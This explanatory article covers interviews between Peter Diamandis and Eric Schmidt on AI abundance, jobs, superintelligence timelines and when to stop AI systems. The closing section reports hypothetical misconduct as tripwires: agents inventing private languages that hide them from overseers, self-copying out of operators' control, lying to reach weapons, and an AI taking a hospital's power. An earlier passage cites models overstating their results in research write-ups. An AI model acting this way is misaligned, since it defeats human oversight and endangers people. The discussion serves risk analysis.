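# Peter Diamandis's interviews with Eric Schmidt on AI risk and superintelligence

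## The interviews and the case for abundance

Peter Diamandis and Eric Schmidt held at least five public conversations about advanced artificial intelligence between 2024 and 2026, which Diamandis released on his podcast, Moonshots. Diamandis founded the XPRIZE Foundation, a nonprofit that offers large cash prizes for technical feats. He has argued for about two decades that technology will make goods such as health care, education and energy cheap and available to everyone, an outcome he calls abundance. Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and then its executive chairman. He has since written two books on AI with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and he invests widely in the industry. Both men expect AI to become far more capable and to create great wealth, but they differ over who would receive it.

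Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the same range of things as a human, about as well. Schmidt uses superintelligence, or ASI, to mean intelligence equal to or beyond that of all humans combined. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction. Recursive self-improvement means AI improving AI, so that each gain speeds up the next. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it.

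### The conversations

| Moonshots episode | Setting | Date | Speaking with Schmidt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Abundance360 summit | Published April 2024 | Diamandis |
| 127 | Panel in Riyadh | October 2024 | Diamandis and other panel members |
| 183 | Studio in Santa Monica | Recorded June 2025, published July 2025 | Diamandis and Dave Blundin |
| 206 | Future Investment Initiative conference, Riyadh | Recorded October 2025, published November 2025 | Diamandis and Fei-Fei Li |
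| 241 | Abundance Summit | March 2026 | Diamandis and Blundin |

Blundin, who co-hosts the podcast, runs the venture capital firm Link Ventures. Li is a Stanford computer scientist and the chief executive of World Labs, a company that builds AI models of three-dimensional space. Episode 207, released the same week as episode 206, also features Schmidt, but Blundin conducted the interview, so it doesn't show Diamandis's views. The March 2026 session appears to be the latest conversation between Diamandis and Schmidt.

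The settings were friendly. Two of the five conversations took place at a summit that Diamandis runs; the programme of Singularity University's *2026 Abundance Summit* lists him as founder and curator. The Riyadh session with Li lasted about 25 minutes on a conference stage. Only episode 183, at close to an hour and a half, was long enough for extended answers, and most of Schmidt's detailed reasoning comes from it. The automatic transcripts of episodes 183 and 206 of Moonshots (both 2025) do not name the speakers. The speaker is usually clear from context, though a few lines could belong to either host. The Singju Post (2026) published a transcript of the March 2026 session with speakers' names.

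Li used "superintelligence" more loosely in Riyadh than Schmidt does. She took the everyday meaning to be AI that is better than any human, and pointed out that AI already meets that standard in translating between dozens of languages, fast calculation and breadth of knowledge. Schmidt's standard is the combined ability of everyone alive, so a forecast that superintelligence is near is a much stronger claim by his definition than by hers.

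### What each man has at stake

At the March 2026 summit, the two men retold the story of their first lunch. Schmidt asked for the highest level of XPRIZE membership, Diamandis named $2.5 million, and Schmidt agreed before they discussed anything else. Diamandis thanked him on stage for years of support.

Schmidt's larger interests are in the industry itself. He became chief executive of the rocket maker Relativity Space in March 2025 after buying a controlling stake, and months later co-founded Bolt Data & Energy, which is developing power plants and data centres in West Texas, according to Blum (2026), in *How former Google CEO Eric Schmidt is motivated by Henry Kissinger*. He also invested in Li's company. His most valuable known AI holding is a stake of about 1% in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Eric Schmidt's path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall*,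 traced it to a 2021 funding round, when Anthropic was worth $461 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, valued Anthropic at around $1.1 trillion after its stock-market debut in November 2026, which would make a 1% stake worth about $11 billion.

Some of what Schmidt told Diamandis bears on these interests. In both 2025 and 2026 he named electricity as the main constraint on AI, which is also the business case for Bolt. He said at the summit that he favours data centres in space because he owns part of a rocket company. In the same session he praised Anthropic's fundraising and its position among business customers, but did not mention that he owned part of that company too.

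Diamandis is sincerely optimistic about technology, but he also has a commercial interest in promoting that optimism. He sells places at the summit and helped to found a venture capital firm, BOLD Capital Partners. Episode 183 carries his advertisements for Fountain Life, a diagnostics company he co-founded, and for a newsletter aimed at people who want to "see the future before it arrives and profit from it."

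### How AI is supposed to produce abundance

The argument runs from cheap intelligence to faster discovery, from there to falling prices, and finally to access for everyone through the smartphone.

Schmidt himself supplied much of the reasoning about cheap intelligence. Programming and mathematics use small vocabularies compared with ordinary language, and a computer can check its own answers in both. A system can therefore keep practising without sensors or new outside data, and more electricity lets it practise more. In June 2025 he called Diamandis "the author of the abundance thesis" and said that, given enough electricity, AI could generate the intellectual power to bring about that abundance. One of the hosts, apparently Blundin, gave the example of a sales or customer-service call, which may be worth between $10 and $1,000 to a company, while the computing for an AI to handle it costs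 10 or 20 cents.

Discovery speeds up because mathematics and software underlie physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Schmidt argued that the rate of improvement would rise steeply if a million AI scientists joined the human ones, and he hoped in particular for new materials that would help with climate change. Diamandis, who expects even more, said in Riyadh that within five years AI might put people in a position to solve everything. He and Li made a bet on that forecast.

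Diamandis predicted that prices would then fall. Riding in autonomous cars would cost a quarter as much as owning a car, and AI would provide the best medical care free, much as Google had made information free. At the 2026 summit, Schmidt added that companies that make their own components, as Elon Musk's do, can drive down the cost of physical goods too.

Diamandis said in Riyadh that $50 smartphones and Starlink internet access could let all eight billion people carry an Einstein-level intelligence in their pockets, though without Einstein's creativity. Schmidt makes a similar point with a story from his years at Google. A computer science professor in Kenya told him how much he loved Google, and when Schmidt asked why, the professor said his department had no textbooks.

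In his newsletter of 30 November 2026, *Alignment, Containment, and Fear*, Diamandis (2026) stated the goal as food, water, energy, health care and education for every person on Earth. He answered the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who suspects that abundance will come either to AI or to humanity. Diamandis replied that an AI that wants more computing power and energy has every reason to help build fusion plants and space-based solar power, which would lower costs for people too. His reply shows that the two interests can coincide, but it doesn't explain why an AI with its own uses for the energy would share it. Diamandis himself added that humans must write the AI's objectives.

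The argument is weakest outside software. Schmidt observed that driverless taxis were reaching passengers in 2025, more than twenty years after the first public challenges for such vehicles, and attributed the delay to difficult engineering and government regulation. He expected similar delays for robots that work around people. Li told Diamandis in Riyadh that robots were a long way from human dexterity and declined to say that a post-scarcity society was coming. Schmidt also said that schools and governments have little interest in innovation and so will be slow to learn from AI. This is a problem for Diamandis's argument, because education is one of the goods on his list and governments pay for much of the rest.

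The price of access is another difficulty. Schmidt estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $50 billion. In 2025 he reckoned that an owner would have to cover $10 billion to $15 billion a year in depreciation alone, which most of the businesses were not yet earning. The most capable AI research tools then cost $200 a month. Schmidt said that many people could not afford this and described the free versions as a stepping stone. Putting an Einstein in every pocket would therefore require prices far below those of 2025, or someone else to cover the cost.

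Schmidt nevertheless agrees with much of Diamandis's case. He said that once superintelligence is generally available and safe, each person will have a "polymath", the sum of Einstein and Leonardo da Vinci. He also mentioned annual economic growth of 30%, but attributed the figure to people who study productivity and added "we'll see". An economy growing by 30% a year doubles in under three years and is almost fourteen times as large after ten, whereas at 2.5% a year, doubling takes 28 years. Schmidt named no study and did not explain how an economy short of electricity would reach such a rate.

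### Jobs

The most testable of Schmidt's optimistic predictions in episode 183 was that AI would be good for employment over the next five or ten years. One of the hosts had reminded him that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was warning of heavy losses among white-collar jobs. Schmidt conceded that work might look very different in 30 or 40 years.

Schmidt argued from the history of automation, which he said starts with the most dangerous and lowest-status jobs and works upwards. A welder who now operates a robot arm earns more than before, and the company makes more products and more profit. In his view, retraining need not be a barrier, because every worker will have an intelligent assistant. Higher profits and wealth also create new kinds of work, such as Amazon's warehouse and delivery jobs. He said falling birth rates strengthen the case, since a country with fewer workers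 has to automate to keep growing. He conceded that many people would lose their jobs, but expected the overall result to be "more people with higher paying jobs."

Other remarks in the same interview fit this poorly. Schmidt said that junior programmers would go away. He also imagined a finance chief who replaces a team of a thousand engineers with 50 people and finds "something else" for the others. The welder in his example ends up with a better job, but his argument also depends on what happens to the other 950 engineers, which he did not pursue.

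In March 2026 Schmidt told the summit that AI's effects on jobs were visible in software and in some customer service, but not in every field. In October, according to Fore (2026) in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*, he guessed that a company of 10,000 employs "a couple of thousand people who you don't need." He described a friend who had laid off 20% of his workforce, including the "glue people" who plan, coordinate and pass information around. He said employers should find a legal and humane way to move such people on.

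The forecast about total employment runs to 2030 or 2035 and is still open. A guess and an anecdote cannot refute it, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker than it did. The jobs that Schmidt now calls unnecessary are office jobs, and programmers were among the first to feel the change, while the skilled workers who assemble Relativity's rockets do work that he considers beyond current robots. This is nearly the reverse of automation starting on the factory floor and moving up, and an office coordinator who is laid off has no obvious equivalent to operating the robot arm. Schmidt's remaining support is the general claim that people find new work as economies grow richer. That claim has a good record, but it gives little indication of how long the people laid off will wait.

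### Who would get the gains

In Riyadh, Diamandis asked whether AI would level the field between nations or produce runaway winners. Schmidt replied that "there may be a flaw in the argument" for abundance, because it assumes abundance for everyone. Technologies like AI have network effects, meaning that a product improves as more people use it, and these tend to concentrate rewards in a small number of winners. He could imagine a few countries, or a few firms and individuals, taking most of the benefit. He did not doubt that the wealth would exist, but he thought it would most likely go to early adopters, well-run countries and perhaps the owners of capital. He worried especially about Africa, where he saw too few stable governments, strong universities and major industries.

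He had explained the mechanism, which he called learning loops, four months earlier in episode 183. A company launches a product, learns from what its users do and improves the product, which attracts more users to learn from. Because the improvement compounds, a rival who starts only a few months later may never catch up. Schmidt expected about ten new companies on the scale of Google or Meta to grow this way. In March 2026 he predicted that there would be relatively few very large companies and a great many very small ones.

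Diamandis answered that cheap autonomous transport and free AI doctors would reach anyone with a smartphone and a decent connection, and that people now spend much of their money on these things. Li agreed that AI would "democratize" health care, transport and knowledge, but she sided with Schmidt on the main point, that higher productivity "does not necessarily translate to shared prosperity". Shared prosperity, she said, depends on policy, politics and distribution rather than on what the technology can do.

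The two positions are compatible, since Diamandis was talking about what people can consume and Schmidt about who earns and owns. Google, the example Diamandis chose, illustrates both: it gave billions of people free search and made its shareholders very rich. Anthropic's flotation shows the ownership side on a larger scale. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated the holdings of its seven founders at about $20 billion each and those of Amazon and Google at $316 billion combined. The founders have made a non-binding pledge to give away 80% of their shares. These figures do not measure what Claude's users gain. But Diamandis's reply does not answer Schmidt's objection, because a free medical consultation does not pay the rent of someone whose job has gone, and land, political influence and a share in the profits do not become free because software does.

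Schmidt has not pressed the point. Five months after Riyadh, he told the summit audience that "the abundance movement is correct" and did not mention the flaw.

### Purpose

In episode 183, Diamandis raised one serious worry of his own, that human purpose will diminish if the world gets through a dangerous five to seven years. He connected this with *Genesis*, the 2024 book that Schmidt wrote with Kissinger and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie. In Diamandis's summary, the book warns less of a violent end than of a slow erosion of human values, autonomy and judgment. He contrasted the idle, pampered humans of the film *Wall-E* with the exploring crews of *Star Trek*.

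Schmidt discussed autonomy first. He said people must remain able to get up in the morning and do what they want within the law, and that digital systems could become a virtual prison that takes this away. The next speaker, almost certainly Diamandis, worried more that people might stop wanting to overcome anything for themselves if asking a machine is always easier.

Schmidt thinks this underrates how much there will be to do. As a boy he repaired his father's car and mowed the lawn. He now does neither, but he is still busy. He said that managing life in a more complicated world, full of misinformation and of people competing for attention and money, would be "a full-time and purposeful job." Lawyers would use AI to bring more complex lawsuits. People in poorly paid jobs often enjoy going to work, and AI should make them more productive. He said the notion that everyone will sit around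 "doing poetry" "is not happening." In Riyadh he added that people would keep watching other people compete, and would still want a human driver in a Formula 1 car.

The answer is persuasive for a world of capable assistants, but less so for superintelligence as Schmidt defines it, which could presumably handle the misinformation and the lawsuits too. It also fits poorly with abundance, since a life spent fending off deception is not the vacation from survival that Diamandis promises. *Genesis* leaves the matter more open, by Schmidt's account. He said that it raises the question of what it means to be human when most of a person's dealings are with digital things. He gave the example of a child whose toy bear has a personality and grows up with the child, and asked who regulates what the bear says.

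### The direction of the questions

Diamandis often builds his conclusion into the question. In Riyadh he listed Einstein-level AI, cheap phones, satellite internet and humanoid robots, said that commentators predicted a post-scarcity society, and asked Li whether she believed in that vision. In episode 183 he called terrorists with powerful AI his greatest concern, but added that he did not want to "go all negative". At the 2026 summit Diamandis himself asked whether the world would need a "Chernobyl-like" disaster before it took AI safety seriously. He then said he wanted to finish "on a positive note" and asked how to steer superintelligence towards abundance, a question that assumed superintelligence would arrive.

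Schmidt does not always follow Diamandis's lead. He answered that last question by saying that society relies too much on people like him, and that experts in politics, history, psychology and ethics should be working on the problem. He returned to protecting children, having said earlier in the session that chatbots must not lead 13-year-olds to suicide. He also said he was not proposing to slow anything down.

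By November 2026 both men were complaining about the public mood. Schmidt told Axios that the industry talks about "all the negatives" and does a terrible job of marketing its benefits. TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem* countered that millions of people have used these products and can value them while disliking their effects. Diamandis wrote in his newsletter that fear shuts down the planning parts of the brain and that civilisations, like motorcyclists, steer towards whatever they stare at. Yet the same issue contains his most cautious proposals. He asked every leading laboratory to publish the share of its computing power it devotes to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He also backed a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits on model training that the laboratories would not cross until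 they could monitor their systems better.

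## How and when superintelligence would arrive

Much of what Schmidt told Diamandis about the arrival of superintelligence was a view he attributes to others and calls the San Francisco consensus, because everyone he knows in that city seems to share it. According to this view, AI will soon do AI research, each improvement will speed up the next, and superintelligence will follow within a few years. Schmidt finds the reasoning largely convincing, but he expects the process to take longer and has named two things that could hold it back.

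### The San Francisco consensus

Like the case for abundance, the argument begins with programming and mathematics, where AI can practise by checking its own answers. Schmidt calls these fields "scale free" because only electricity limits the practice. He gave an example at the March 2026 summit, in a session transcribed by The Singju Post. A programmer at a start-up writes a description of the software he wants and a test for judging it. He starts the AI at seven in the evening, and it finishes at about four in the morning. At Google, Schmidt said, the same job would have taken him and ten programmers six months. The test is needed because AI systems do not have common sense yet, he said, so people must show them what a good result looks like.

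With enough practice, AI should match the best people in mathematics and programming. In June 2025 Schmidt expected world-class AI mathematicians within a year and world-class AI programmers within one or two. Both forecasts have held up well. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that AI can complete half the time. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), that time grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026. In mathematics, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) said in November that AI was solving extremely complex open problems "at a remarkable clip".

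In the consensus view, AI then moves from programming to AI research. Schmidt described a company with a thousand excellent researchers that switches on an AI research agent. It can run as many copies as its electricity supply allows, perhaps a million, and the copies need no pay, housing or personnel department. AI researchers judge progress by test scores, so the agents have a clear target. Their discoveries go into the next model, which produces better agents that make further discoveries sooner. Progress accelerates, which Schmidt called "essentially a superintelligence moment."

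A million agents is a plausible number. Stewart (2026), in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, estimated that at most nearly two billion agents could run worldwide in the near future, assuming they use cheap models. It is much harder to estimate how much research each agent would do.

### An illustration: what a million agents might add

The following numbers are invented, apart from Schmidt's thousand researchers and million agents. Suppose that each agent does 1% as much useful work as one of the company's human researchers. The company's total research labour, counted in human researchers, is then

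1,000 + (1,000,000 × 0.01) = 11,000.

Labour has grown elevenfold, but output grows elevenfold only if research needs nothing except labour. AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and the agents add none and use some of it up. Suppose labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so that output is proportional to the square root of their product. If the computing power stays fixed, output rises by a factor of the square root of 11, or about 3.3. If every idea needed a fixed amount of computing to test, and the company's machines were already busy all day, output would not rise at all.

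A company that works 3.3 times as fast still does ten years of research in about three. But this is one round of improvement, and an explosion requires many. As a field advances, further improvements usually become harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if each new generation of agents improves enough to more than offset this. Schmidt's description includes the extra researchers and the steeper slope, but leaves out the rising difficulty.

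### The dates

A host of episode 183 told Schmidt that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected an intelligence explosion in about 2026 or 2027. Schmidt replied that this was the San Francisco consensus and that the dates were "probably off by one and a half or two times". The following month he spoke at RAISE Summit's conference in Paris. The organisers' summary of the talk, *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*, gives both the consensus estimate and his own, but for when AI will transform the world, not specifically for superintelligence.

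| Occasion | San Francisco consensus | Schmidt's own view |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, episode 183 | About 2026 or 2027 for the explosion to begin | Too early by a factor of 1.5 to 2; superintelligence within 10 years |
| July 2025, Paris | About 3 years | About 6 years |
| October 2025, Riyadh | 3 to 4 years | Longer than that |
| March 2026, Abundance Summit | 2 to 3 years | No figure of his own |

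The consensus forecast moved about seven months earlier between Riyadh and the 2026 summit. In Riyadh, in October 2025, the estimate was three to four years, or late 2028 to late 2029. At the summit in March 2026, it was two to three years, or spring 2028 to spring 2029.

Schmidt's own figures are compatible. Doubling the three-year consensus gives the six years he mentioned in Paris, or 2031, and "within 10 years" means 2035 at the latest. If he still applied his factor in March 2026, he would have expected superintelligence between 2029 and 2032. He did not explain where the factor came from, and it looks more like an experienced manager's allowance for delay than a calculation.

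Schmidt was more confident about a smaller step. In June 2025 he said that within five years, by 2030, every field would have its own AI "savant", an expert system specialised in that field. He repeated the forecast in a post quoted in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail* (Smith, 2025). In November 2026, Hong tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Even having a savant in every field would not amount to superintelligence by Schmidt's definition. He said the real question was whether the savants would "unify", and he did not answer it.

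### Two meanings of self-improvement

In June 2025 Schmidt said that AI had "already crossed" into recursive self-improvement. Nine months later he told the summit that recursive self-improvement was "not happening yet". The statements differ because he was using the term in two different senses.

In 2025 Schmidt defined recursive self-improvement as a computer continuing to learn. He said systems were already learning from their own reasoning "within limited functions" but could not yet set their own objectives or come up with their own questions. In 2026 he used the term only for a system that could follow an instruction to start, learn everything, discover things and report back. Having just spent a week reviewing research on the subject, he said that laboratory tests showed self-improvement in limited cases, which he compared to demonstrations, and that scientists disagreed about how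 to go further. His view of what AI could do was therefore much the same in both interviews, although he had narrowed his definition of the term.

The mechanism in the San Francisco consensus lies between these two senses. The agents must improve the next model, which requires more than learning from their own reasoning. But they can do much of this without choosing their own goals, because people can set target test scores. A weak version of this process is already running. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), which drew on a July 2025 expert workshop, found that leading companies were using their own systems to speed up research and that each generation was helping to build the next. The experts disagreed about how far the automation could go.

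METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives an idea of how fast this weak version is. In a pilot, METR randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used only one script, so the result may not generalise, and people still did part of the work. But the better model did make its users faster at one AI research task, and the consensus depends on better models having this effect.

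### Changing the objective

Schmidt's first reason for expecting delay is that AI cannot yet make the most original discoveries. In episode 206 of Moonshots, Li said that an AI with all of today's data on the movement of the stars could not deduce Newton's laws of motion, and she did not expect "tomorrow's AI" to do so either. Schmidt similarly said that a computer containing everything known in 1902, three years before Einstein published special relativity, could not have invented the theory.

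Schmidt called the obstacle the "non-stationarity of objectives". Developers train a model towards a fixed goal, such as winning a game or answering a question correctly. An AI trained to predict the positions of the planets might do so extremely well without looking for a law that also explains why apples fall, because it isn't rewarded for finding one. A scientist, however, can decide partway through that a different question is more interesting. Schmidt thought the greatest discoverers were experts in one field who noticed that a pattern they knew would solve a problem in an unrelated one. AI could try to imitate this by testing one combination after another, but there are so many that the cost would be "insane". He concluded that real superintelligence probably needs another breakthrough in algorithms.

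He also mentioned a more ordinary limitation. AI systems in 2025 could not quickly feed their results back into themselves, the way a mathematician can use a proven theorem in the next proof, though he said some approximations existed.

If Schmidt is right that a breakthrough is needed, the dates in the table are much less certain than they look, because extending a trend in test scores can't predict when a missing idea will turn up. In June 2025 he said that research on the problem was under way and that "we won't know for years". Believers in the consensus could reply that a million research agents are the most likely source of the idea. They may be right, especially if people point the agents in the right direction, but the agents would have to make the kind of discovery they are supposed to be bad at.

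Some evidence suggests that choosing a research question is harder for AI than answering it. Hall and Myers compared AI-designed research with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Political science is very different from relativity, but Schmidt's account would predict this pattern.

### Electricity

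The other limit is electric power. Schmidt told Congress that AI would require another 92 gigawatts in the United States, and at the 2026 summit he described this as the shortage expected by 2030. In the June 2025 interview, episode 183 of Moonshots, he said that a big nuclear power station produces one gigawatt, which makes 92 stations. In March 2026 he equated the same shortage to about 60 plants, assuming about 1.5 gigawatts each.

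Either number is far beyond what the country is building. Schmidt said it had completed two nuclear plants in about 30 years and was starting essentially none. A planned 300-megawatt small reactor would not supply power before 2030, and filling the gap would take more than 300 of them. He therefore expected most of the power to come from traditional suppliers. One of the hosts wondered whether AI might invent a better energy source before a new fusion plant could open. Schmidt said nobody knew what AGI would deliver, and he wasn't counting on it.

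Schmidt was less worried about money. At his estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, 92 gigawatts would cost $4.6 trillion. He rounded this up to $5 trillion over five years and thought American investors could raise it. He doubted that greater efficiency would solve the problem, because in his experience programmers soon find new uses for any computing power they save. More computing power was still producing better models, and he had seen no sign of the gains levelling off.

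Electricity matters to the consensus because it limits both the number of agents and the experiments they can run. But the 92 gigawatts are an estimate of what the whole American industry will want, and include power for serving ordinary customers. Schmidt gave no estimate of what superintelligence itself would need. A company that was short of power could move some of its computers from customers to research, at the cost of revenue, so a national shortage might slow the leading laboratories less than the headline figure suggests. (China, Schmidt noted, has plenty of electricity.)

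### The bet

Diamandis's forecast that AI will solve everything within five years is more optimistic than the consensus. Schmidt told him in Riyadh that it was likely to come true, though he expected the greatest gains in mathematics and software and thought anything that depends on the physical world would take longer. Li did not believe that AI would solve all the fundamental problems of mathematics, physics and chemistry in five years, and Diamandis proposed a bet.

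Diamandis and Li appear to have agreed to settle their bet at "FII14", the conference's fourteenth edition, which should take place in 2030. Neither named a stake or a judge, and their claims could both turn out to be right. Diamandis predicted that discovery would be growing at a "super exponential rate", while Li denied that all the fundamental problems would be solved. AI could be making discoveries every day in 2030 with plenty of fundamental problems still open, and Li argued that people will keep thinking of new ones. Her side of the bet, as she worded it, is very safe. The results in mathematics since then are much better evidence for Diamandis's claim about the pace of discovery than for the idea that science is about to run out of problems.

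### How good AI was at AI research in 2026

Nobody can run the Newton and Einstein tests on an ordinary model, because its training data already covers Newton and Einstein. Epoch AI ran a much smaller version. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how it asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a new training method. For comparison, Epoch AI chose a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen this method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

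Both models did badly. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain was 15% of the human method's after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, and it seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated how good and original the results were. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper still did not fully solve the task. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was "far from automating AI R&D", but added that recent models scored far better than models would have a year earlier.

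*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a different part of the job, with a much more impressive result. It measured how well a model chose experiments and interpreted the results on eight AI research problems, while a separate AI wrote all the code. The standard was the best human attempt at each problem, from 24 experts who worked under the same conditions. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached comparable results with 2.3 times less computing, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but even at the low end the model needed less computing than the best experts.

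This matters for the bottleneck in the illustration above because choosing experiments twice as well has the same effect as doubling the computing power available for them. If an AI were 2.3 times as efficient across all of the imaginary company's research, output would rise about fivefold instead of 3.3-fold.

The two studies can be reconciled because they tested different kinds of work. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a fixed problem with a score that was quick to check, the kind of work where the consensus expects AI to excel. Epoch AI's task also had a score, but scoring well required a new idea. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a similar distinction and warns against treating success on narrow, checkable tasks as proof that self-improvement is close. Schmidt's position in March 2026, that AI was an excellent partner for researchers but could not yet be left to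 discover things by itself, still fits these results.

The speed of improvement gives the consensus more support. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When they put this trend into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, which is within the San Francisco range and earlier than Schmidt's six-year estimate. They called the substitution naive. It assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue and that skill on eight quickly checked problems carries over to AI research in general. The quality of the models' final results, unlike their efficiency in using computing, showed no sign of acceleration and was still doubling only about every 15 months.

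## When an AI system should be stopped

If AI could begin to improve itself within a few years, somebody has to decide in advance what would justify switching a system off. Schmidt proposes a set of tripwires, which are observable behaviours showing that a system has become dangerous enough to warrant intervention. He has given several versions of the list since 2024. Some items are clear signs of danger, but others are abilities that he and Diamandis want AI to have.

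### The tripwires

In the April 2024 interview, Schmidt named three signs that an AI system should be stopped, according to a summary of Moonshots' *Ex-Google CEO on Government AI Policy & Deepfakes*: recursive self-improvement, agents inventing their own languages, and advanced mathematics done without human help. He worked with a group of about 20 scientists who thought AI was safe for the moment but worried about the future. In June 2025, on Moonshots episode 183, he added a system that sets its own objectives, one that copies itself out of its operators' control, and one that lies to get access to weapons.

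Schmidt did not specify a test for any of these. The table gives a plausible reading of what people would see in each case.

| Tripwire | Year | What people would observe | What it signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 2024 | Repeated gains in ability that nobody directed | Capability, and danger if nobody can control it |
| Agents inventing their own language | 2024 | Messages between agents that people cannot read | Loss of oversight |
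| Advanced mathematics without human help | 2024 | Correct solutions to open problems | Capability |
| Setting its own objectives | 2025 | Work towards goals that nobody assigned | Capability, with danger depending on the goals |
| Copying itself out of its operators' control | 2025 | Unauthorised file transfers, or copies running elsewhere | Danger |
| Lying to get access to weapons | 2025 | False statements to whoever controls access | Danger |

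Schmidt explained the danger of self-improvement in a 2024 talk at Harvard, which Nikola excerpted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In his example, somebody tells a computer to learn everything, starting now. It learns about French, science and politics, and eventually learns that it needs electricity and decides it needs more. It then hacks into a hospital and takes the hospital's supply. The computer harms patients without meaning to, because almost any open-ended goal is easier to reach with more resources.

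In a conversation at the TED conference in April 2025, Schmidt narrowed this condition for stopping a system to self-improvement "which you can't control", where nobody knows what the computer is learning, according to the transcript in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*. This matters because companies already practise a weaker form of self-improvement that people direct. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that people still selected the research goals in August 2026.

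Even so, Schmidt has been as inconsistent elsewhere as he was with Diamandis about whether AI has crossed this tripwire. At a 2025 event held by a think tank he founded, he said that computers were "now doing self-improvement" and "don't have to listen to us anymore", according to City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control*. Taken literally, this describes uncontrolled self-improvement. In a second Harvard talk, he put self-improvement two to four years away, according to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Teaching Itself?*. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026) reproduces a later social-media post, from November 2026, that quotes him as saying it was "occurring now, this month". The post does not name the occasion, so it is weaker evidence than the transcripts. His shifting definition of self-improvement explains some of the differences. But operators would need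 a fixed definition to act on this tripwire, and Schmidt has not supplied one.

Schmidt illustrated the private language at TED by asking the audience to imagine that each of them was an agent. The agents work together in English until one decides that a computer language would be more efficient. Anyone watching would then have no idea what they were doing, which might be "something really bad or really amazing." The loss of oversight alarms Schmidt, and he called it "the limit, in my view" in *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, a 2024 interview in Noema. Watching for a private language is sensible, but agents that keep to English could still lie or use code words, so readable messages don't prove that a system is safe.

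Advanced mathematics is the hardest item to justify because it is not harmful in itself and other people can check a proof. It could still be an early sign that self-improvement is near, because in the San Francisco consensus, AI masters mathematics and programming before it takes over AI research.

Schmidt no longer seems to regard advanced mathematical ability as a reason to stop an AI system. In October 2026 he told the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that AI had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems in the previous month. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, he treated this as progress towards AI that makes original discoveries. If advanced mathematics was ever a threshold for stopping AI, AI has crossed it, and Schmidt was right not to demand a shutdown. It would be better to treat such ability as a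 reason for closer testing.

The tripwire about objectives conflicts with Schmidt's hope for an AI that can change its goals partway through a problem, as a great scientist does. He said at TED that he was working on this, and success would trigger the tripwire. A useful tripwire would have to distinguish an AI chemist that picks its next experiment, which is setting an objective within a job that people gave it, from the computer that takes a hospital's electricity, which has gone far beyond its job.

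Copying is easier to judge, because hardly any legitimate task requires an AI to copy itself secretly to outside computers. Schmidt said in June 2025 that this had not happened, but that some theorists expect it eventually because developers program these systems to keep learning. People would need to detect the attempt before it succeeded, because switching off a single machine would no longer be enough afterward.

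At TED, Schmidt said an AI system should be stopped if it gained direct access to weapons, and two months later he added the condition that it lied to get that access. Armed forces may deliberately connect AI to weapons, so the added condition helps distinguish a disobedient system from an authorised one. But it would miss accidents. In 2024 Schmidt worried about a runaway agent in China launching a weapon because it treats the situation as a game, which it could do without lying to anyone. "Meaningful human control" of weapons, which Schmidt supported and described as a US military rule, would cover that case better.

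### "Pull the plug"

Schmidt did not always take such scenarios seriously. While at Alphabet, Google's parent company, he dismissed the idea of superintelligent machines modifying themselves to become evil as "just a movie script", according to Caltech's *Alphabet CEO Sees AI Helping Spur Scientific Discovery*.

By 2024 Schmidt had changed his mind. At Harvard he repeated a scenario he attributed to "Sam" at OpenAI, presumably its chief executive, Sam Altman. In it, computers talk to one another in a language people can't understand, and their collective intelligence rises very rapidly. Schmidt responded, "We're going to unplug them all."

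Schmidt used the phrase "pull the plug" in the Noema interview the same year. The phrase appears as a question in the printed version, as though he were only raising the possibility, but he was firmer in the recording. Gardels, who conducted the interview, quoted the spoken words in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (2026): "Pull the plug. Literally, unplug the computer."

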